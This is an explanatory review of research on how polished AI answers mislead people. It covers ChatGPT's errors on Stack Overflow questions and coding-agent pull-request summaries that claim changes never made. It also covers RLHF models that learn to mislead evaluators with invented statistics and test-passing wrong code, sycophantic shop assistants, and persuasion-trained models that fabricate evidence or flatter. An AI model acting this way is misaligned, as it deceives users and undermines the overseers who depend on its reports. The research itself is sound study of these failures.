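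Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that could show whether people prefer streaming text because it suggests effort or because it is easier to follow. Everyone would see the same answer over the same length of time, but it would appear at a readable pace for some and mostly in a final burst for others. Half of each group would learn that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model has done. This information should weaken the preference if it comes from perceived effort, but make little difference if it comes from ease of reading. Before giving any overall opinion, participants would judge how likely a specific claim in the answer was to be correct. With answers of known accuracy, these judgments would show whether streaming changes what people believe or only how they explain their votes.

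## Well-written wrong answers to programming questions

Someone who asks a chatbot for code can usually run it, a more direct check than most of the earlier experiments allowed, so programmers should depend less than other users on how an answer reads. But the answer also contains prose explaining the problem and why the code solves it, and a reader can judge that prose without running anything.

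*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions.

### Errors in 517 answers

The researchers chose 517 questions from the site, with similar numbers from the most, moderately and least viewed, and from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About a third were conceptual, a third asked how to do something, and a third asked for help with faulty code. They gave each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time, and kept the first answer.

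Two of the researchers labelled the errors sentence by sentence, comparing each answer with the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials. Once their labels agreed closely in practice rounds, they divided the remaining answers between them.

They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% verbose, meaning they contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. An answer counted as incorrect if even one sentence was wrong, so some of the 52% may still have solved the problem. The table shows the types of error, and an answer could have several.

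| Type of error | Share of incorrect answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | Explaining the benefits of a technique to someone who asked how to use it |
| Factual | 36% | Inventing a link |
| Code | 28% | Giving code that doesn't produce the desired result |
| Terminology | 12% | Labelling Python code as Perl, another language |

Only 2% of the code errors were mistakes of syntax, the grammar of a programming language, while 48% involved faulty logic and 39% involved the wrong use of existing software components. A computer reports a syntax error immediately, but code with faulty logic can run and give a wrong result with no error message. GPT-3.5 had learned the syntax of code better than how to make it work correctly, much as models learn grammar more easily than facts.

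Kabir and colleagues also ran 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers through a program that counts words in psychological categories. ChatGPT used 24% more words about causes, such as "because", and 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps". It did not use significantly more words expressing certainty, such as "always". It may therefore have sounded confident mainly because it hedged less. That could be enough to persuade readers, since Zhou and colleagues found that people often relied on answers whose opening words expressed neither certainty nor much doubt.

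### Twelve programmers and eight questions

The researchers then asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to judge answers to eight questions picked at random from the 517. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants saw a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to each question in the same font and layout, rated both, and chose the one they preferred. They could search the web and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and judged about five pairs each, for a total of 56.

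Participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, although they all tested code from at least one answer. Seven said that logical, insightful explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. Two said they had trusted ChatGPT because it wrote like a human.

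Programmers in the study chose the human answer about 65% of the time and ChatGPT's about 35% of the time, despite its errors. They also rated human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21. The study is often misread as showing that programmers preferred ChatGPT's wrong answers to people's right ones.

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong, compared with 62.5% of all the ChatGPT answers in the study. Participants chose ChatGPT about 20 times, so they preferred roughly 15 wrong answers, when 12 or 13 would be expected if correctness had made no difference. That gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that errors attracted participants, but there is also no sign that they picked ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

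The 39% figure is imprecise too. If participants saw all eight questions equally often, they judged about 35 wrong ChatGPT answers, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. The researchers also don't report how often participants rejected correct answers, so the figure can't show how well participants could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The evidence that style caused the mistakes comes from participants' own explanations, and people often don't know what influenced them. ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in substance as well as style. Participants could tell which was which 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have affected their ratings.

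The 52% figure depends on which questions were chosen. ChatGPT made errors on 45% of the most viewed questions, which averaged 28,750 views, and 58% of the least viewed, which averaged 42. An equal mixture therefore overstates the error rate on questions that programmers often look up.

The choice of model matters more. Kabir and colleagues gave 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong to GPT-4, which answered six correctly. If GPT-4 had also correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 did, about 37% of its answers would have been incorrect.

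### A plausible answer and two tests

An invented example shows how a conceptual error can survive a quick check. The organiser of a workshop has a list of names in the order people signed up, and some people signed up twice. The organiser asks how to remove the repeats in Python while keeping the names in order. A chatbot might give this answer:

> A Python set can't contain duplicates, so converting the list to a set removes them. Sets don't keep track of order, so `sorted()` then puts the names back in order: `unique_names = sorted(set(names))`. This is short and readable, and it works for a list of any length.

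The code runs and the first sentence is true, but the second is misleading. The organiser meant sign-up order, whereas `sorted()` puts names in alphabetical order, and the phrase "back in order" hides the difference. Kabir and colleagues would class this as a conceptual error, because the answer solves a different problem from the one asked.

| Names in the list | Result the organiser wants | Result of the code |
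|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Ana, Cleo | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Cleo, Ana, Cleo, Ben | Cleo, Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

The first test passes only because these people happened to sign up in alphabetical order. The second reveals the mistake. If the workshop had two places, Ben would get one and Cleo, who signed up first, would not. A correct version is `list(dict.fromkeys(names))`, which keeps the names in the order they first appeared.

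### Agents that run their own tests

Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, so the 52% figure doesn't indicate how often they are wrong. Many programmers also now use *coding agents* instead of copying code out of a chat. These are programs in which a language model plans a task, edits files, runs commands and tests the result.

Testing removes many errors of the kind found in the 2023 answers before a user sees them. Code that calls an invented function, for example, fails as soon as the agent runs it. Misunderstood requests are harder to catch by testing. An agent that wrongly takes "in order" to mean alphabetical order may write a test that expects the same order, and its code will pass.

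Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers found agents' code difficult to review, and some took the shortcut of treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. A passed test is better evidence than good prose because it depends on what the code does, but it only covers what the test's author thought to check.

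*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Users can also end up with correct code that they don't understand. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left them to write it. Novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Agent users who pasted in their requests and accepted the edits automatically understood their code less well than other agent users, though they may have been weaker or less interested students to begin with.

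### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow also surveys developers every year, and in 2025 it asked how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output (Stack Overflow, 2025). Of the 33,244 who answered, 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it, including only 3% who trusted it highly. The most common frustration, which 66% reported, was with "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

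The 2026 survey asked about trust in a different way, and 14,304 people answered. Stack Overflow (2026) gives these results:

| Trust in the output of AI tools or agents | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
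| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise to 87% from 31% the year before. But the two questions are not comparable, because a developer who trusts only what is easy to verify could well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. The 31% figure is also uncertain, since Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put it at 29%.

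A question about agents gives a better comparison. In 2025, 57% of respondents strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy. By April 2026, the share was 47% in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey of 1,100 people. In that survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run without supervision. All these respondents chose to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, so they may not be typical of developers.

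The surveys also record only how much developers say they trust output, and don't show what they do when checking it is tedious. Almost half say they trust output they can easily verify, but some may verify it by reading the code and others by seeing that the agent's tests passed.

### Summaries of unread code

After changing a dozen files, a coding agent typically writes a few tidy paragraphs about what it did. Users who haven't read the changes have little else to judge the work by, so they now rely on these summaries much as they relied on ChatGPT's polished explanations in 2023. A model can write an equally fluent summary when the job is unfinished.

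Some of these summaries appear publicly in *pull requests*, proposed changes to a project that someone reviews before accepting. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used a simple scoring method to check 23,247 pull requests by five agents. It compared, for example, the kinds of file a description mentioned with the kinds the agent had changed. The method flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. This is probably an underestimate, because the method found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample.

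The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly inconsistent with the code. The most common fault, in 45% of them, was claiming changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes.

Reviewers accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others, which suggests that a misleading summary often fails to persuade them. Much of that gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests, of which reviewers accepted only eight. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Some of the rejected requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and work-in-progress labels. Accepting a flagged request was not necessarily a mistake, because the code can be sound even if its description is wrong.

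*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' notes on individual steps matched the code better than people's notes, but that agents' summaries of whole pull requests were slightly weaker. Reviewers who skip the code depend most on those summaries.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions resembled their code changes at least as closely as people's descriptions resembled theirs, and concluded that the agents' descriptions were generally consistent with the changes. However, resemblance is a weak test of accuracy. The description "Removes repeated names and keeps the list in order" closely resembles the code in the workshop example, but it would mislead the organiser in the same way.

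## How training for human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers train models using ratings from people who often can't check everything an answer claims. If these people give high ratings to answers that only look right, training makes the model produce more answers like that.

### From ratings to training

RLHF usually starts with a model that has been through pretraining and some fine-tuning on example answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the two stages that follow. In the first, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, along with a record of which one people preferred. They use these pairs to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. The formula is the one behind the arena rankings, applied to single answers instead of whole models:

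P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Developers adjust the reward model until the answers people preferred tend to get the higher scores.

In the second stage, the language model answers many requests and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It also applies a penalty for straying from the starting model:

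training reward = reward model's score − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift into repetitive or strange text that happens to score well.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards in this process:

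- *True correctness* is what developers want, such as a program that works.
- A *human rating* is one person's opinion of the answer, usually formed in limited time.
- The *reward model's score* is an estimate of that rating, and it is what training directly increases.

If the reward model misjudges what people like, training can produce answers that people dislike, and developers will probably notice. Raters' mistakes about correctness are harder to notice, because the people who test the finished model may make the same mistakes.

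A simple score shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model imitates its raters perfectly, and they score each answer by

score = correctness + w × style

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, style runs from 0 to 1, and the weight on style, w, is 0.5. These raters care more about correctness than style, since a right answer in the worst style scores 1 and a wrong answer in the best style scores 0.5.

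The model can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and RLHF doesn't add to its knowledge. Its style starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.8. Each score represents the chance that a hurried person approves the answer, and any score above 1 counts as certain approval.

| | Accuracy | Average score | Answers approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 50% | 0.6 | 55% | 10% |
| After RLHF | 50% | 0.9 | 70% | 40% |

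Approval rises by 15 points because the model can improve only the style part of its score. If it could also learn more right answers, accuracy would rise too. But the penalty for distance may still favour style, because changing a model's tone may move its probabilities less than correcting its mistakes. Accuracy can also fall, as it did in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned for warmth.

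### What raters miss

Human raters respond to style. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the texts' quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

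In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer in a particular style, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
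| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but earned only £0.60 for each pair of answers, which gave them little reason to check thoroughly.

The percentages are rough because they come from only about 60 answers per style. The researchers also already suspected that assertiveness would hide errors, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer facts to get wrong. Still, the gap between the two groups was about 5 points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce.

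Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways.

Raters may penalise doubt more than they reward certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that, in four public preference datasets, words of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Words of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). These differences are small, and raters may have had good reason to reject some hedged texts, since a writer who hedges may be more likely to be wrong.

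### Hedges and length in reward models

A reward model trained on those four datasets had a much clearer preference. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Models trained with RLHF partly followed the same pattern. GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty before RLHF, and certainty more often than doubt after it.

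*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar test, which attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high confidence scores, even for answers that people had rejected.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested the same older reward model and four newer ones, including the leader of a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but". Adding that phrase to right answers lowered the models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

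The researchers partly corrected this without retraining. They compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then removed the average difference before the model calculated a score. When a corrected model could identify the right answer, it tended to score plain wording higher, and when it couldn't, it tended to score hedged wording higher. This made hedging a somewhat useful sign that an answer might be unreliable. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

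Singhal and colleagues used RLHF to train small Llama models on three kinds of request, and the answers grew longer for all three. The average answer to general questions went from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word pieces). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the rise in reward remained for general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

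They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On general questions, the resulting answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

Length can't be the whole explanation, even though the judges were language models, which may favour long answers. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on general questions, although it was longer on average than answers from the model trained with the length rule. The researchers suggest that training for length also made the answers more descriptive.

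Developers have since tried to remove the preference for wordy answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The older reward model picked the right answer more often when it was wordy. Several of the newer ones picked it less often when it was wordy, so a short wrong answer could beat a long right one. Developers can evidently reverse a bias they know about, but all five reward models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged ones.

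### Higher approval without higher accuracy

A language model trained with a biased reward model won't necessarily mislead people. Wen and colleagues tested whether such training does have this effect, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model was given a passage of about 5,000 words or word pieces, then had to choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. A program was correct only if it passed every test for that problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

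The researchers used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, both with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was trained to imitate the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they gave each program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

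Thirty-five people from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and they did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. An evaluator counted as approving an answer if they put its chance of being correct above 50%.

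| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The researchers calculated the false positive rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

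This is worse than the polish in the table of ten answers, which raised a reader's confidence in right and wrong answers equally. If people become readier to accept everything, approval should rise much more than errors, because every extra acceptance adds to approval, but only accepting wrong answers adds to errors, and accepting right ones reduces them.

For programs, evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 points and their errors by 14.4, so almost all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs. On the reading task, when the reward came from untimed judgements, errors rose by more than approval did. This implies that evaluators also rejected more right answers, so RLHF had made it harder for them to tell right from wrong.

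Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third), so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Evaluators also didn't reduce their effort. They used the full three minutes on answers in the reading task from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

### How the trained models misled people

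Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the inventions were more convincing after RLHF. On a question about moving research funds to open-access journals, the original model defended its wrong answer with general remarks about costs, while the trained model defended the same answer with precise figures for the benefit to Britain's economy. An evaluator replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which revealed its errors.

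These features affect an answer's content as well as its style. Invented statistics add claims, and a consistent argument for a false conclusion may contain more false statements than a muddled one. The training reward was based on the whole answer, so it could strengthen any wording or content that raised the score.

The programs persuaded people even though they became harder to read, which the fluency heuristic would not predict. Wrong programs written after RLHF had more complicated logic and were less often divided into small, named parts. Evaluators struggled to follow them and relied instead on tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a wrong program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. For the same problem, a wrong program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

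An automatic detector did no better. Wen and colleagues adapted a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs written by the researchers' own models.

### Training on true correctness

The researchers also trained models by rewarding an answer to a reading question only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions from the main experiment. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than in that experiment. Most of the increase in how convincing wrong answers were therefore came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

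The control looks less impressive on the reading task, where the reward depended only on the chosen option, not on the argument for it. The arguments were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure, which meant approving neither wrong answers nor right ones. The improvement was clearer on programs, where evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

### How far the result generalises

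Evaluators had three minutes for the reading task, in which most people would need about fifteen to read the whole passage. They therefore had to rely on the model's argument and a quick search of the text. More time would probably have reduced their errors, but people often ask a chatbot about a long document to avoid reading it.

The programming reward was deliberately weak, and a company that runs a full set of tests would catch many of these programs. But the reward imitated the evaluators quite well. Its correlation with their judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 correlation between their judgements and true correctness. There were also only ten programmers, and the rise in their individual error rates was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

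The models in the experiment are old and small, and were trained on a single task. They may have had little room to improve correctness, which would have made persuasion the easier way to earn a higher reward. A stronger model could more often earn that reward by finding the right answer, but it could also argue better for a wrong one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the problem grows or shrinks as models improve.

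### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked at what a model says when the truth would disappoint the user. Its title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. The experiment used small Llama models as assistants in a simulated shop. A customer asks for a particular feature, and the assistant's information indicates that the cheapest product has it, lacks it or might have it.

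The table shows how often one of these models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

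The study used equal numbers of the three cases, so the assistant's information supported about 73% of these claims before training (87.5 out of 120.2) and 39% after it (97.8 out of 250.2). Training made a "yes" from the assistant much weaker evidence that the product had the feature. Yet more than 80% of the trained assistant's answers in the shop got the top satisfaction rating.

The training seems to have changed the model's claims more than its ability to work out the answer. When the researchers asked the question in multiple-choice form, the model's probabilities still reflected much of the information it had, but its claims to customers no longer closely matched those probabilities.

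True but misleading statements, such as praise for a fund's past returns with no mention of its risks, also became more common. Liang and colleagues estimated that the harm such statements did to customers' choices nearly doubled.

An assistant in a shop has an unusually strong incentive to say yes, and it was rewarded before customers could discover that a product lacked the feature. On two other sets of requests, one about politics, RLHF increased each kind of misleading language by only about 4 to 10 points. A language model did most of the classifying and usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges often disagreed with each other about what counted as misleading.

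### Training models to persuade

Some researchers have trained models specifically to persuade people. Their studies show what can happen when a reward depends on changing people's minds, but not what ordinary RLHF does.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. For each turn of a new conversation, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one the reward model scored highest.

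Choosing replies with the reward model increased the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models on 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect. Choosing replies with the reward model added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

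The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The amount of information in a conversation probably helps explain this. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The reward model also favoured replies with more claims. People can check few of these claims during a live conversation, so each one may make the argument more convincing whether or not it is true.

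A smaller study suggests that training on preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Some texts came from a Llama model at successive stages of training. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests to persuade, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The better argument in each pair was the one that had changed readers' opinions more.

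In a study by Dalmiere and colleagues that wasn't preregistered, fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' opinions by *d* = 0.30. Preference optimisation added only 0.03, which was not significant. With about 175 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.24, so the study can't rule out a useful gain. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning data, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

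The reward model helped in the first study, while fine-tuning helped in the second. The larger study's reward model learned from tens of thousands of new conversations, and it selected replies without changing the model that wrote them. The most likely explanation for the apparent disagreement is that feedback makes a model more persuasive only if the feedback contains new information about what persuades people.

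Unlike those two studies, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model invents more when its reward depends on being believed. It used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

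When the juror started out doubtful, training raised the average change in the juror's view from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for. Across the study, they used over 25% more kinds of dishonest or coercive tactics.

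Honest tactics, such as logical arguments, also tended to go with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not depend on whether the juror was persuaded by a sound inference or an invented witness.

The prosecutors made fewer dishonest arguments at the same level of persuasiveness when the researchers combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty. Training them to recognise fabrications did not reliably help by itself. No people took part, however, and an argument that persuades a simulated juror may not persuade a human one.

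### Rewards based on checkable answers

Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. This sets w to zero in the simple score, so sounding right adds nothing to it. Wen and colleagues trained a control on true correctness, and its results suggest that such a reward can raise accuracy with far fewer extra false positives.

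However, the check has to be thorough. Rewarding programs for passing two simple tests, which is also a checkable result, raised false positives by 18.3 points. The faulty code for the workshop list could have earned the full reward in the same way.

A checkable reward may also encourage guessing instead of honest doubt, as Kalai and colleagues argued about tests, unless it subtracts a point for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects

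p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

from answering and 0 from "I don't know", so answering pays only when *p* is above 50%. Even this rewards the decision to answer and not the wording, so a model that is 55% sure could still sound certain.

Rewards that a program can check also leave most of a model's prose to be shaped by other training. A program can compare a final number with the known answer, but it can't easily judge whether the explanation is honest or the tone suits the evidence. Many requests, such as advice on a career or a summary of a political dispute, have no known answer to check against. To improve these replies, developers still need people's ratings or a reward model that imitates them.

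## Whether feedback and expertise weaken the effects

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer. People who use a chatbot for months might do better because they later learn of some of its mistakes, and experts might notice mistakes immediately. Researchers have tested both ideas, but most of their experiments vary whether the advice is correct or whether people receive any, not how it is worded. These experiments can show when people stop following bad advice, but not which surface cue, if any, persuaded them to follow it.

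### Learning from a bad record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong.

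In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an answer they had chosen. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

In one experiment, 123 students were shown the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In another experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference, with 90%, 88% and 89% switching.

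The last question in both experiments was one the participant felt very unsure about, and the researchers estimated that people this unsure would switch answers about 40% of the time by chance. Still, a switching rate of 61% is high for an adviser that has just been wrong four times in a row. People who got feedback on this adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their trust had fallen further than their reliance.

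A third experiment, with 420 students, made switching harder. Each person's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers assigned feedback at random. For some people, they also replaced the conversation with a *hint*, a single line giving the adviser's answer and no reasons. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

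| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, 48% of people followed an adviser that had been wrong every time, and 38% followed the reliable one. The difference isn't statistically significant, so people couldn't tell the two apart and didn't prefer the bad one.

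Feedback did not reduce the number of errors people adopted. Averaged over the two advisers, about 44% of people gave up a correct answer after a conversation with feedback, and about 43% did so without it. With feedback, people were misled less often by the adviser with a bad record, but more often by the one with a good record, which was wrong for the first time. Feedback taught them how far to trust the source, but not how to recognise a bad argument. That is useful when a chatbot's past accuracy predicts its next answer, but less useful when a usually reliable chatbot makes a mistake.

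People without feedback still noticed some errors. During the first four conversations of this experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But those who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Feedback may have allowed people to draw that conclusion, much as it does for listeners who learn that a confident witness was wrong.

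### Hints, human advisers and flattery

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints persuaded 17%. This is the study's closest test of an answer's style, but a conversation adds arguments and replies to objections as well as length and friendliness. The instructions also differed, describing the source of the hints as "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversational source simply as an adviser.

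An adviser's record mattered for hints too. A good record multiplied the odds of switching by about 8 in conversations and 5 for hints, which was not a significant difference, although the gap between good and bad records was much larger in points for conversations (46, compared with 19). People can therefore learn how reliable a source is even when it gives no reasons, and conversation may add to the persuasive effect.

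The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback, and nobody learned in advance which kind of adviser they had. People ended up with the model's answer in 83% of conversations and the human's in 65%. In the last conversation, the model's success rate was 90% if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

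Style might explain some of the model's advantage. Its messages were about four times as long as people's, and 94% of those who talked to it recognised it as an AI. But its arguments also differed in substance. It used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. When defending the truth, human advisers made false statements, such as that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall", in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. These errors may have made human advisers less convincing even when they were defending the right answer.

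The researchers also had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the adviser and participant disagreed, flattery in the adviser's opening message was associated with 2.5 times the odds of success, which would raise a 50% chance to about 71%. No other tactic in an opening message predicted success. The adviser may have flattered people who already seemed open to persuasion, although the analysis accounted for whether the participant's first message disagreed or asked probing questions. Flattery can't be essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive while using it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

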